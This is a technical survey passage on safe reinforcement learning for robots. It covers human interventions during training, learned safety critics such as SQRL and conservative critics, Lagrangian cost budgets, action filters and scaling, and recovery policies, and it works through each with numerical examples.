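HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test trials on each of 12 tasks and subtasks, including inserting memory cards and fitting a car dashboard with two arms. It also assembled a whole IKEA shelf in 10 out of 10 attempts. Most tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, and the timing belt task took 6. Imitation policies had an average success rate of 49.7 per cent, even though on most tasks they were trained with the same number of episodes and a comparable number of interventions.

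The corrections mattered a great deal on the hardest tasks. When Luo and colleagues replaced them with 200 demonstrations, the success rate fell to 48 per cent on memory insertion and to zero on the dashboard task. On the tasks for which they plot interventions, the share of time steps in which the operator intervened fell to zero during training.

This is less direct evidence about safety, because the experiments measured success, speed and human effort rather than damage. The assembled computer booted, which suggests that training did not damage its delicate parts, but a force-limiting controller was also protecting them. The reward also records little beyond whether the task is finished. An operator who stops the arm before it crushes a connector gives the robot a better movement to learn from, but does not label crushing as harmful. HIL-SERL can therefore learn to avoid crushing the connector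 without learning a safety cost that another policy could use.

### Too fast to correct

The Atari overseer could stop an action before it took effect because the researchers slowed the game down. A robot operator usually sees a movement that has already begun. At ten actions a second, a robot completes eight actions in the 0.8 seconds that the Pong overseer needed for one observation. At the ledge, where one action leads from "near" to the lip, a person who reacts that slowly would be too late to help.

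Luo and colleagues ran into this limit when training a robot to whip a single block out of a Jenga tower without toppling it, and to flip an object in a pan. They judged real-time corrections impractical for the whip and undesirable for both tasks. The robot instead learned from demonstrations and its own attempts, and reached a 100 per cent success rate on each task. Toppling a toy tower does no harm, but the operator could not have saved a valuable one.

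A network trained to imitate the human overseer can check actions far faster than a person can. But training it still requires examples in which a person had time to judge the action, and the agent may find the network's errors, as in Road Runner. It is easy to slow down a game to give the person that time, but impossible to slow down a falling robot.

### When the operator is wrong

People's corrections are also not always better than the actions they replace. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with robot control supervised simulated arms during training and tended to step in when progress stalled. According to a reference estimate of each action's value, the human's action was better than the robot's in 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections, and the lower figure is close to chance. This result concerns progress on the task, and people may well be better at recognising an imminent crash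 than at aligning a peg.

*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents SiLRI, a system designed for operators who make mistakes. It starts with 20 demonstrations and fits a model of what the human does in each state, including how much the human's actions vary. The robot should stay close to the human's actions where they are consistent, as when people pick up an object, but has more freedom to follow its own value estimates where they vary, as when people try to hang a decorative knot on a small hook.

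Write h(s) for the human's average action in state s and Q(s, a) for the value the robot expects from action a. The policy learns to choose the action that maximises

[Q(s, a) − λ(s) × (distance between a and h(s))²] / (1 + λ(s))

The multiplier λ(s) rises when the robot's actions differ from the human's by more than the human's own actions vary, and falls toward zero when they stay within that margin. In one task its average rose above 1 early in training and later settled around 0.3, so the weight on imitation, λ/(1 + λ), fell from more than half to about 23 per cent. λ is a penalty for departing from the operator's behaviour, not for causing harm.

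In tests on four tasks with no human help, SiLRI succeeded in 53 of 60 trials and HIL-SERL in 25. When the researchers moved the objects during the attempt, SiLRI succeeded in 41 and HIL-SERL in 12. HIL-SERL scored far below its original 100 per cent, probably because Zhao and colleagues let objects move up to 30 centimetres along each axis, left the arm's rotation unconstrained and trained for about an hour at most. On the knot task, SiLRI held a 100 per cent success rate after 60 minutes. An episode counted as a success only if nobody intervened, so the operator had stopped intervening by then.

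Zhao and colleagues' instructions to operators show how far this use of intervention has moved from preventing catastrophes. The operator completes the first three to five episodes. After that, if the robot deviates badly, the operator should leave it alone until time runs out, and should step in early only after it has gone badly wrong twice in the same place. They found that frequent help makes the policy depend on it, and that letting the robot explore is often more effective. This advice is sensible for teaching a robot to close a bin, because fixed limits on the arm's position protect the equipment. An overseer who had to prevent every accident would need to step in before each one happened.

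### How often people still step in

An intervention rate can end at zero even if people had to intervene often earlier in training. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports averages for five tasks on a real arm. With an established method, a person controlled 47.1 per cent of the robot's steps, and training took 80.7 minutes. The new method reduced these figures to 32.3 per cent and 63 minutes, and raised the success rate from 58 to 82.5 per cent. Hands-on time therefore fell from about 38 minutes per task to about 20. In *Res-HIL* (2026), people had to keep intervening for longer on a hard peg-insertion task than on an easy one.

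Some researchers now train a program to do part of the intervening. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports 57 per cent fewer human interventions than HIL-SERL across five real tasks, with average success 8.6 per cent higher. As with the earlier Blocker, a learned overseer handles routine cases. This reduces the time a person spends steering, but not necessarily the time spent watching. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a follow-up whose intervention program learns alongside the robot's policy, still lets a person override the robot as an external safety layer.

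## How a safety critic learns to foresee failure

It is easy to see that a robot has fallen over or dropped a cube, but much harder to write down in advance every posture, speed and grip that leads to a fall or a drop. Advocates of learned safety costs base their argument on this difference. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) argue that hand-written constraints can bias or slow learning and do not carry over to new robots and surroundings. They point out that learning has replaced manual engineering in many other applications and ask why safety should be an exception.

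In this approach, the designer supplies only the failure label, and a safety critic learns which ordinary states and actions lead to failure. At the ledge, nobody would have to know beforehand that being near it is dangerous, or stand watch. Unlike the value estimate V, the critic's output concerns failure alone, so an engineer can train the critic on one task and use it on another.

### Passing the warning backwards

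Srinivasan and colleagues call their method SQRL, for "safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning". Its critic learns from this recursion:

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × γ × E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here I(s) is the failure label of the present state, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy takes there, and E is the average over random outcomes. If the present state is unsafe, Q is 1 regardless of what happens later. Otherwise, Q is the average predicted risk one step later, multiplied by the discount factor γ. For each recorded step, the training program computes the right-hand side with a slightly older copy of the network, then adjusts the current network to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and that value.

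Suppose the robot at the ledge has fallen once, moving from "far" to "near" to the lip and then over. The critic starts with a predicted risk of 0 everywhere except "fallen", and each update completely replaces the old prediction. With γ = 0.9, the first pass through the recording raises the predicted risk at the lip to 0.9. The second pass raises the risk of advancing at "near" to 0.81, and the third raises the risk of advancing at "far" to 0.729. One fall is enough because the program can replay the recording.

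The risk of braking at "near" takes more experience to learn, since the robot slides onto the lip only one time in five. When it does, its predicted risk there is 0.9, so the average is 0.9 × (0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.162. Here are the values the critic should reach if the robot always brakes at "near", for three discount factors:

| State and action | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.5 | True chance of a fall |
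|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the lip, either action | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Near, advance | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Near, brake | 0.162 | 0.098 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Far, advance (then brake) | 0.146 | 0.069 | 0.025 | 0.2 |
| Far, brake | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With γ = 0.9, an action filter with a risk threshold of ε = 0.1 does not let the robot advance from "far", the last place where braking is certain to work, whereas the failure label alone would give no warning there.

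With γ = 0.5, advancing from "far" scores only 0.025, so the filter allows it, although the true chance of a fall is 0.2. The default settings of Srinivasan and colleagues, γ = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, would allow it too. At γ = 0.7, even a failure that is certain to happen seven steps later scores only 0.7⁷, or about 0.08, which passes the filter. Setting ε to 0.1 therefore caps the chance of failure at one in ten only if γ is close to 1 or failures follow soon after mistakes.

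Discounting limits how far back a failure raises the critic's risk estimates. Without it, the recursion also may not converge to the correct values. Suppose a robot has stopped permanently at "far". Its next state is the same as its present one, so with γ = 1 the recursion reduces to Q = Q, which any number satisfies. If the network starts with a mistaken risk of 0.4 there, the updates never correct it. With γ = 0.9, successive updates shrink the mistake to 0.36, then 0.324, and eventually to almost nothing.

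### Whose future the critic predicts

An action's risk depends on the policy that follows it, so the critic has to estimate risk under a particular policy. Training the critic on everything the agent has ever done makes it overestimate the risk.

Suppose that early in training the robot advanced half the time when it reached "near". With γ = 0.9, the average risk at "near" under that policy is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.162 = 0.486, so advancing from "far" scores 0.437. If the designer now accepts more risk and sets ε = 0.2, the filter would use that score to forbid the robot to advance from "far". But the score is based on the robot advancing half the time at "near", where the filter now makes it brake. Under the filtered policy, advancing from "far" scores only 0.146, which is below ε.

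Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic to evaluate the filtered policy. The filter depends on the critic, and the critic's training data depend on the filter, so the researchers improve both together over many rounds.

Training has two phases. In pre-training, the agent practises an easier task in a setting where failures are tolerable, such as a simulator. It explores with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. At intervals, the agent runs several episodes with the filter on. These episodes are kept in a separate, smaller data store and used to train the critic. During them, the agent favours actions whose predicted risk is just below the threshold, since these are the most useful for locating the boundary.

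In the second phase, fine-tuning, the agent learns the target task. The filter checks every action, and training also penalizes the policy for proposing risky ones. If no candidate action passes, the agent takes the least risky. In the experiments, these actions typically steadied the robot but earned little further reward. The next section compares other ways to act on the critic's output.

The implementation departs from the theory by drawing the next action a′ from the unfiltered policy when it computes the recursion's target. This was a workaround because, early in training, the critic overestimated risk so much that it rejected most safe actions. The recorded episodes still come from the filtered policy, but the forecast at each step is based on an unfiltered next action.

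### Spiders, quadrupeds and a cube

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL in three simulated settings. In the "drunk spider" task, an agent whose movements contain random noise has to reach a goal. It can cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer, safe route around them. The second task uses Minitaur, a small four-legged robot that pre-trains at 0.3 metres per second and then has to learn to run at 0.4. In the third, a five-fingered hand first learns to rotate a cube by 90 degrees, and then has to rotate it by 135 degrees without dropping it.

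| Task | Failures with SQRL during fine-tuning | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Drunk spider | Fell in about 1 per cent of cases | Other methods also learned the task, but not safely |
| Minitaur | Fell about 5 per cent of the time | SAC without a critic fell about three times as often |
| Cube | Fewest drops of any method | SAC dropped the cube more often but performed the task better |

The comparison methods also included constrained policy optimisation, an ensemble of value estimates, a method that optimises for performance in bad outcomes, and one that adds the critic's risk estimate to the reward. All had the same pre-training, so extra practice alone does not explain SQRL's advantage. On Minitaur, SQRL also learned faster and more steadily, probably because falls cut the other agents' episodes short. On the cube task, the filter was too cautious.

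The spider took the long way round the lava when the threshold ε was 0.05, and crossed the bridge when it was 0.2. An engineer can therefore use ε to adjust how much risk the agent takes, even if ε is not a true probability because of the discount.

These results support the claim that what a critic learns about danger in one task can transfer to a similar, harder one. The failure rates in the table exclude the falls and drops during pre-training, so they do not measure the total number of failures. All three tasks were simulated, and each target task closely resembled its practice task.

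Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that every policy the agent tries during fine-tuning keeps its discounted probability of failure within ε. The proof assumes that the critic is exact and that pre-training covered every state and action the agent will meet later. It also assumes that any action that can lead directly to failure does so with a probability above ε, and that every non-failure state has some action that may avoid failure. This last assumption is false at the lip and at any other point of no return. Srinivasan and colleagues do not claim that the assumptions hold in their experiments. The first two assumptions are the most worrying in practice, because an agent learning a new task will reach states it has not visited before.

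### When the critic is too hopeful

A neural network produces a number for any state and action, including those unlike anything in its training data, so its prediction for an action the robot has never tried may be little better than a guess. The prediction can also be wrong for an action the robot has tried several times. The robot has about an 11 per cent chance (0.8¹⁰) of braking ten times at "near" without sliding, and its data would then show no risk in braking there.

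The agent misses an opportunity if the critic overestimates an action's risk, but the filter lets the action through if the critic underestimates it. Searching through many candidates makes the second error more likely to affect what the agent does. Suppose the filter considers 100 actions, all with a true risk of 0.3, and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each action has only a 2.3 per cent chance of being rated below 0.1, but the chance that at least one is rated that low is about 90 per cent. Errors for similar actions are usually correlated, so the real figure would be lower. Still, the agent tends to choose actions whose danger the critic underestimates, much as it did with the Blocker in Road Runner.

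One remedy is to bias the critic toward overestimating risk. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, do this by adding a term to the critic's training objective. The program minimises

α × (average Q of recorded actions − average Q of the current policy's actions) + ½ × average squared error against the recursion's target

The first part lowers the predicted risk of actions in the recorded data and raises it for actions that the current policy would choose. The weight α sets how strongly. If the critic were a simple table, the minimum would be easy to find. Write π(a|s) for how often the policy now chooses an action and β(a|s) for how often it appears in the data for that state:

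Q(s, a) = target + α × (π(a|s) / β(a|s) − 1)

With α = 0.1, if the policy chooses an action 40 per cent of the time and the data contain it 10 per cent of the time, the action's predicted risk rises by 0.3. If the policy chooses another action half as often as it appears in the data, that action's predicted risk falls by 0.05. Predictions are therefore too high on average over the policy's own choices, though not for every action. The critic overestimates risk most where the agent is moving away from what it has tried, because the critic has the least evidence there.

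The correction applies to unfamiliar actions in familiar states, because the states in the formula all come from recorded data. In a state the agent has never visited, the critic's estimate still depends on how the network generalises.

### What the bound promises

Bharadhwaj and colleagues use the overestimate to bound the probability of failure after every policy update, where many earlier methods aimed only at a safe final policy. With high probability, the new policy's chance of failing in an episode is at most

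d + ζ − Δ / (1 − γ) + √(2δ) × γ × M / (1 − γ)²

Here d is the cost budget, in this case the permitted probability of failure, and ζ is the error from estimating the old policy's failure rate with a limited number of episodes. Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the change in risk. The last term accounts for how the new policy may visit different states from the old one. In that term, δ limits how far the policy may move in one update, and M is the largest change in expected risk that the update can cause in any state. A cautious critic and small updates both tighten the bound.

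For example, with γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and M at its worst-case value of 2, the last term is about 2,800. That is useless as a limit on a probability unless Δ cancels it, which would require a Δ of about 28. But the program caps predicted risks at 1, so the critic cannot overestimate a change in risk by more than 2. Lowering the required Δ to 2 would mean making δ about 200 times smaller, and the policy would learn correspondingly slowly. M may be far below 2 in practice, so the method can work much better than its worst case, but the formula then shows why caution helps without guaranteeing that any particular robot is safe.

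The proof also assumes that every action the agent takes has passed the filter, but the program draws up to 100 candidate actions and takes the least risky one if none passes.

A further theorem shows that if the permitted failure rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of training steps so far, total failures grow no faster than √t. Training for four times as long therefore only doubles the limit on total failures. Failures become rarer as training continues, but the theorem does not rule out early ones.

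The experiments used five simulated tasks: steering a point or a car around traps, pushing a block with a robot arm without toppling it or, in a separate task, without leaving a marked area, and walking on four legs without falling. The critic received only a binary signal indicating whether a failure had occurred. Bharadhwaj and colleagues report failure rates up to 50 per cent lower than those of earlier safe-exploration methods, with comparable or better task performance. Constrained policy optimisation and a critic built from an ensemble also eventually came close to zero failures, but the conservative critic did so much earlier in training.

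Quite a few failures still occurred with the permitted failure rate set to zero. The average dropped below the threshold only after about 500 episodes of up to 500 steps each. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute this mainly to the critic's inaccuracy early in training. A bias toward caution makes little difference until the critic has learned to predict failures.

### Asking only about the next half-second

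The recursion builds each prediction on other predictions, so an error in the prediction for "near" spreads to the prediction for "far". Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, avoid most of this by labeling each recorded moment according to whether the robot failed within the next H steps. The critic then learns from these labels to classify moments as safe or unsafe.

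At the ledge, with a horizon of three steps, one in five recordings that advance from "far" and then brake would be labeled unsafe. A simple classifier would learn a risk of 0.2, the true chance of a fall. With a horizon of two steps, all these recordings would be labeled safe at "far", because the fall comes on the third step. A discount gradually reduces the weight of more distant failures, while a horizon excludes every failure beyond a set number of steps.

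The full method also multiplies the weight of an unsafe label by 0.95 for each step between the state and the failure, because a state long before a fall may have had little to do with it. A consistency term discourages sudden drops in the safety score along a safe stretch and quick climbs on the way to a failure. Another term makes the critic less sensitive to small changes in its input.

Ju and colleagues also keep safe and unsafe examples in separate stores and draw 80 per cent of each training batch from the unsafe one. As the policy improves, failures become rare, and a critic trained mostly on recent successes could forget them, as the Pong agent apparently did. The separate store prevents this, but a classifier trained mostly on unsafe examples will generally overstate risk, so its output is better read as a warning score than as a probability.

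To deal with unfamiliar states, the program trains five critics from different random starting points. Their estimates should agree where data are plentiful but tend to differ where data are sparse. The program averages only the most pessimistic 40 per cent, or two of the five. If the critics put the chance of staying safe at 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.50, the ordinary average is 0.78, but the average of the lowest two is 0.55. Unlike the conservative loss, this method can respond to unfamiliar states as well as unfamiliar actions. It fails if all five critics make the same mistake.

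They trained the system on a simulated Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, on flat ground, and then tested it with stronger pushes and on uneven terrain. They compared its warnings with those of SafeFall, an existing fall predictor designed to trigger a protective fall:

| | Receding-horizon critic | SafeFall |
|---|---|---|
| Average warning before a failure, flat ground | 30 steps (0.6 seconds) | 12 steps (0.24 seconds) |
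| Average warning before a failure, uneven ground | 25 steps (0.5 seconds) | 17 steps (0.34 seconds) |
| Unsafe episodes missed, flat / uneven | 8.0% / 17.6% | 16.8% / 24.8% |
| False alarms in safe episodes, flat / uneven | 7.4% / 6.1% | 1.6% / 1.3% |

The longer warning matters because a robot that has already begun to topple may be unable to recover, but it comes with more than four times as many false alarms. The warning times are easier to interpret than the reported overall accuracy, about 62 per cent for both systems on flat ground, which is hard to reconcile with these error rates. A critic that misses 8 per cent of unsafe episodes and wrongly flags 7.4 per cent of safe ones should be right at least 92 per cent of the time.

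When the critic's output also corrected the robot's actions, the robot stayed upright more often than with an ordinary policy or a rival learned safety layer, both when pushed and when noise disturbed its commands. Compared with a version built on SafeFall, it did better under pushes and about equally well under noise. Of the four horizons tested, 25 steps (half a second) worked best overall. With a one-step horizon, the critic detected danger too late, while a 50-step horizon was harder to learn and made the robot too cautious. These simulated tests measured robustness after training. They are good evidence that the critic foresees falls, but they do not measure how many falls occurred while it was learning.

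### The sum of the harm or the worst moment

If a failure label ends the episode, each episode contains at most one violation. When violations can recur or vary in size, a critic that predicts summed cost can rank behaviors differently from one that predicts the worst future state. Suppose one robot arm exceeds its force limit by 1 newton ten times, and another exceeds it by 5 newtons once. The first arm is worse by summed cost (10 against 5), but the second is worse by largest violation (5 against 1). The sum is the better measure if the harm is gradual wear, while only the worst moment matters if a part snaps at 4 newtons over the limit.

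Predicting the worst state comes from reachability analysis, a branch of control theory that works out from which states a system can stay out of a forbidden region for ever. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, use a safety margin g(s), which is positive in acceptable states and negative in failed ones, for example the distance to an obstacle. Without chance or discounting, the recursion for a fixed policy is

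V(s) = min{g(s), V(s′)}

The value of a state is the smallest margin the robot will have from then on. If it is positive, the robot never fails. Because the value is a minimum, any number of safe steps cannot offset one collision.

In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gong and colleagues say a budget on average cost is unsuitable for hard limits such as avoiding collisions, but they also identify weaknesses in predicting the worst state. If a robot arm makes ten small violations and one large one, and then learns to avoid the ten small ones, the critic's estimate stays the same because the largest violation hasn't changed. The agent could also add any number of smaller violations without making the estimate worse. The plain recursion also applies only when both the environment and the policy are deterministic.

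For settings with chance, Ganai and colleagues predict the probability of ever reaching a violation:

φ(s) = max{I(s), E[φ(s′)]}

At the ledge, φ equals the true chance of a fall, which is 1 on the lip and 0.2 at "near" if the robot brakes. Since I(s) is either 0 or 1, this is the same calculation as SQRL's recursion with γ = 1. So when the label is one bit and a single failure ends the episode, summed cost and worst state lead to the same critic, apart from the discount. Ganai and colleagues use this probability to decide how to weight reward against safety. They measure the harm itself by its discounted sum, so that small improvements still count.

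Averaging a margin is more misleading than averaging a yes-or-no label. If a stopped robot has a margin of +1 and a fallen robot has −1, braking at "near" has an expected worst margin of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. This is positive, so braking looks safe despite the one-in-five chance of a fall. A designer could make the average negative by setting the margin for falling to −10, but would then have to choose a large enough penalty again. Rao and colleagues handle disturbances by training an adversary that tries to make the robot fail. If the adversary, rather than chance, decides whether the robot slides onto the lip, the value is that of the worst case, −1. For dangers that remain random, their proof has to assume that the critic gives a negative value to every action that might leave the safe region.

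Their main contribution is to combine this critic with the reward in a single value. Leaving out the adversary, the recursion is

Q = (1 − γ) × min{r, g} + γ × min{r + E[next Q], safety value}

The safety value caps how much an action's expected reward can count. If an action has an expected future reward of 80 but a safety value of −5, the cap cancels the reward and the agent has no reason to choose it. In safe states, the cap must be high enough not to interfere, so the designer multiplies the safety margin by a constant K. With rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.99 and a smallest safe margin of 0.1, the proof requires a K of about 1,010. As that margin approaches zero, the required K grows without limit. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that large values of K can make training numerically unstable, and in practice they tune it by hand.

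The joint method's trained policies were tested in 11 simulated environments, mostly walking and running tasks, with 1,500 trials in each. Their average cost per trial never exceeded 0.03. On a one-legged hopping robot, the joint method earned an average reward of 3,267 at a cost of 0.03. Two methods that enforce a cost budget with an adjustable penalty earned 1,074 and 755, at costs of 0.97 and 0.40. A separate safety filter had zero cost there but earned only 1,170. On a two-legged walker, one of the budget methods earned more than the joint method (3,963 versus 2,870), but its cost was 0.25, while the joint method's was zero.

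These are strong results for finished policies, but Rao and colleagues point out that the guarantee is lost when neural networks replace tables. The method also needs full knowledge of the state and a well-defined, continuous safety margin. For a running robot with a speed limit, the margin is the limit minus the speed. A camera can show that a wet glass has fallen from a robot's hand, but someone would have to work out how to measure how close the glass is to slipping.

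## How the safety cost steers the agent during training

A safety critic can predict a fall, but to prevent it, the designer has to connect the prediction to the robot's behaviour. A penalty in the training objective makes future versions of the policy less likely to choose harmful actions. An action filter takes effect sooner, because it blocks or weakens a risky action before the robot carries it out. A handover gives control to a recovery policy, which steers the robot back to safe states.

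### A price on harm

Since the right size for a fixed penalty is hard to know in advance, the Lagrangian method, a common way of solving a CMDP, adjusts the penalty during training. It charges a price λ for each unit of safety cost and looks for the policy and price that solve

max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0, of: expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d)

The program improves the policy at the current price, then updates the price, and repeats:

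λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d))

The penalty weight rises while the agent's safety cost is over the budget d and falls while it is under. The step size η controls how fast the weight changes. The max keeps the weight from going negative, because a negative weight would reward the agent for causing harm.

Suppose a robot can take a risky route that earns a reward of 10 at an expected cost of 0.2, or a safe route that earns 8 at no cost, and the limit on expected cost is d = 0.05. Subtracting λ times the cost makes the risky route worth 10 − 0.2λ, so the two routes tie at λ = 10. The best permitted policy takes the risky route one time in four, which gives an expected cost of 0.05 and an expected reward of 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 8 = 8.5.

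Training matches this mixture only on average, and only after λ reaches about 10. Suppose that λ starts at 0, η = 1, and the agent always takes the better route for the current λ. Each round on the risky route raises λ by 0.15, so the agent takes that route for 67 rounds before λ passes 10. If each round contains 100 episodes and each failure costs 1, the robot fails about 1,340 times in those rounds, while the budget allows 335 failures. After that, λ stays near 10, with three safe rounds offsetting each risky one. The average cost from then on matches the budget, but each individual policy takes the risky route either always or never. A designer who stops training and keeps the latest policy may therefore get one whose cost is four times the budget.

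A larger step size shortens the dangerous early period. With η = 20, λ passes 10 after four rounds. But real agents change their behaviour gradually, so λ can climb far above 10 before the cost falls, and the agent may then stay overly cautious for a long time. Starting λ at 10 would avoid the early failures, but the designer would have to know the reward and cost of each route in advance.

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, trace the instability of such methods to the two-sided search, in which the policy and the price keep changing in response to each other. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, found that the starting value of λ strongly affected their Lagrangian comparison methods, and they tuned it heavily for each task. They also found a plain fixed penalty surprisingly effective. (A later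 section examines how often Lagrangian methods break their budgets on benchmarks.)

The penalty weight λ is updated from measured cost, which covers only harm that has already happened. A safety critic predicts future harm, so the policy update can account for that too. In one of the methods that Thananjeyan and colleagues tested, the program adds a penalty of λ × (predicted risk − ε) to each proposed action, which immediately discourages an action that leads to a fall several steps later. A high λ makes the agent less likely to take such an action but does not block it.

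### Scaling the reward down

Another way to use the prediction is to multiply the reward by a weight that shrinks as the episode's total cost approaches the budget. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, add the cost so far in the episode to the critic's prediction of what is still to come. Call this total C. The weight is

[1 − b^(C − d)] × b^d / (b^d − 1)

where b is a constant above 1. The second factor makes the weight exactly 1 when C is 0. With their settings, b = 3 and d = 25, the weight is still 0.996 at C = 20. It falls to 0.67 at 24, 0 at 25, −2 at 26 and −26 at 28. The agent therefore keeps nearly its full reward until it is close to the limit, and then loses it abruptly.

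This rule uses each episode's own total, whereas the Lagrangian method uses the average over many episodes. In the two-route example, the predicted cost of the risky route is 0.2. Zhang and Guo cap the prediction at d, so C is 0.05 and the weight is 0. The agent then always takes the safe route and earns 8, half a point less than it would earn with the permitted mixture.

The formula also assumes that rewards are positive. If a task gives a reward of −1 per step to encourage speed, a weight of −2 turns it into a reward of 2, and the agent gains by exceeding its budget. A designer could avoid this by shifting the rewards, but adding a constant to every step's reward can change which policy is best, as discussed in the section on termination.

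Zhang and Guo loosen the limit early in training, starting at twice d and lowering it to d over the first 1.5 million of 10 million steps. They reason that an inaccurate critic would otherwise penalise harmless behaviour, and that the agent needs room to explore. This makes sense in a simulator, but on a physical robot it would allow the most damage when the critic is least reliable.

They tested the method on six tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation problems with hazards. Over three runs, its average cost stayed close to the limit of 25 per episode, and its average reward was higher than that of PPO-Lagrangian, a standard Lagrangian method that also roughly kept to the limit. This is reasonable evidence that the agent can earn reward while keeping to a cost limit, but a limit of 25 violations per episode has little to do with keeping a robot from breaking.

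### Refusing an action or shrinking it

An action filter doesn't wait for the policy to improve, but it runs into difficulty when every available action exceeds the risk threshold ε.

In the ledge example with γ = 0.9, let ε = 0.15. Advancing from "far" has a predicted risk of 0.146, so the filter allows it. At "near", advancing has a predicted risk of 0.81 and braking has one of 0.162, so the filter rejects both. The filter has therefore let the robot reach a position where every action is rejected, including braking, which would probably save it.

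The next step depends on how the filter is implemented. Thananjeyan and colleagues describe SQRL's filter as drawing new actions from the policy until one passes, which would never end at "near" because no action would pass. Srinivasan and colleagues' own rule is to take the least risky candidate, which here is the brake.

Choosing the least risky candidate action works well at the ledge because there are only two actions, and one of them is braking. On a robot with a dozen motors, the candidates come from a policy trained to do the task, and a policy that has learned to run may never generate the movement that would stop a fall.

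Refusal also interrupts the agent's behaviour abruptly. Dawood, Siddiquie and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling*, instead scale down risky actions. A small network, the regulator, receives the state, the proposed action and the critic's predicted cost, and outputs a scaling factor ρ between 0 and 1 for each part of the action. If a robot proposes 2 newton-metres at one joint and 1 at another, factors of 0.25 and 1 reduce the first to 0.5 and leave the second unchanged. To reduce the chance of underestimating the danger, the program trains two cost critics and gives the regulator the higher of their predictions.

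A regulator trained only to minimise cost would learn to freeze the robot. Its training objective therefore includes a second term. For a single motor it minimises

predicted cost of the scaled action − κ × log ρ

As ρ approaches 0, −log ρ grows without limit, so shutting the action off completely is never worthwhile. The constant κ sets how strongly the regulator preserves the original action. If the predicted cost is proportional to the size of the action, k × ρ, the best factor is κ/k, capped at 1. With κ = 0.1, an action with k = 0.05 is unchanged, one with k = 0.4 shrinks to a quarter of its size, and even one with k = 10 keeps 1 per cent of its size.

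Scaling down the agent's actions helps only when smaller actions are safer. Dawood and colleagues argue that they are for many robots, since high torque wears out joints and large contact forces damage legs. But sometimes safety requires a strong action. At the ledge, a regulator that halves the brake command makes a fall more likely, and a stumbling robot may need a fast, forceful step to catch itself.

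In simulated locomotion tasks, Dawood and colleagues report higher returns than recent methods and up to 126 times fewer constraint violations, with each comparison averaged over three runs. The speed limit in their main example suits the method particularly well because smaller commands generally produce slower movement.

### Turning back while it is still possible

A handover addresses the problem of missing candidates by giving control to a policy trained for a different purpose. In *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017), a forward policy attempts the task, and a reset policy learns to return the agent to the start. The reset policy earns a high reward in states similar to the starting state, such as standing upright.

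The reset policy also has a critic. Before the robot takes an action chosen by the forward policy, the program checks the critic's estimate of how well the reset policy could return afterwards. If the estimate is below a threshold Q_min, the program cancels the action and the reset policy takes over. When the reset reward is 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, the estimate is roughly the probability of a successful return. A person or the simulator has to reset the scene only if the reset policy fails a set number of times in a row.

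This critic learns reversibility, which is only a proxy for safety. Driving off a cliff or breaking a glass is usually both irreversible and unsafe, but chopping an onion is irreversible even when it is the point of the task. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore assume that the agent can return from at least one of the states that earn the maximum reward.

In simulations, an agent trained with the method learned to push a puck to a target with half as many external resets as ordinary training. On a task where a two-legged robot runs along a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many and earned substantially more reward. These comparisons mostly measure saved labour, because ordinary training resets the scene after every episode, even when nothing has gone wrong. The effect of the threshold, Q_min, is better evidence about safety. In a small gridworld, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut external resets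 by 78 per cent without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task.

Too high a threshold can stop learning altogether. Eysenbach and colleagues trained several copies of the critic and compared rules that abort when all the estimates, their average, or any single estimate falls below Q_min. In the gridworld, agents using the average or the any-single-estimate rule failed to solve the task at high thresholds, probably because the reset policy never practised returning from distant states and so its critic never learned that it could. In the continuous robot tasks, the choice of rule made little difference. Having several critics mattered more, since the agent with only one failed to learn the puck task and still needed many resets.

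### A policy trained only to avoid harm

Returning all the way to the start takes time, and a robot beside an obstacle may only need to step back. Recovery RL, the method of Thananjeyan and colleagues, trains a recovery policy to reach any nearby state where the safety critic predicts little risk. At each step the task policy proposes an action a, and the program applies the rule:

- if the predicted risk of a is at most ε, carry out a
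- otherwise, carry out the recovery policy's action

The task policy learns only from the task reward, and the recovery policy learns only to minimise predicted risk. Neither policy has to balance reward against risk, so there is no penalty weight λ to tune. The critic and the recovery policy first train on recorded violations, whose role the next section covers.

When the recovery policy overrides the task policy, Thananjeyan and colleagues store the action that the task policy proposed, together with the outcome that followed. Suppose the task policy proposes "advance", the recovery policy brakes instead, and the robot stops. The program stores "advance, stopped", so the task policy learns as if advancing near a ledge makes the robot stop. If the program stored "brake, stopped", the task policy would not learn what its own proposal leads to and might keep making it. Without this relabelling,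 the agent rarely completed the task.

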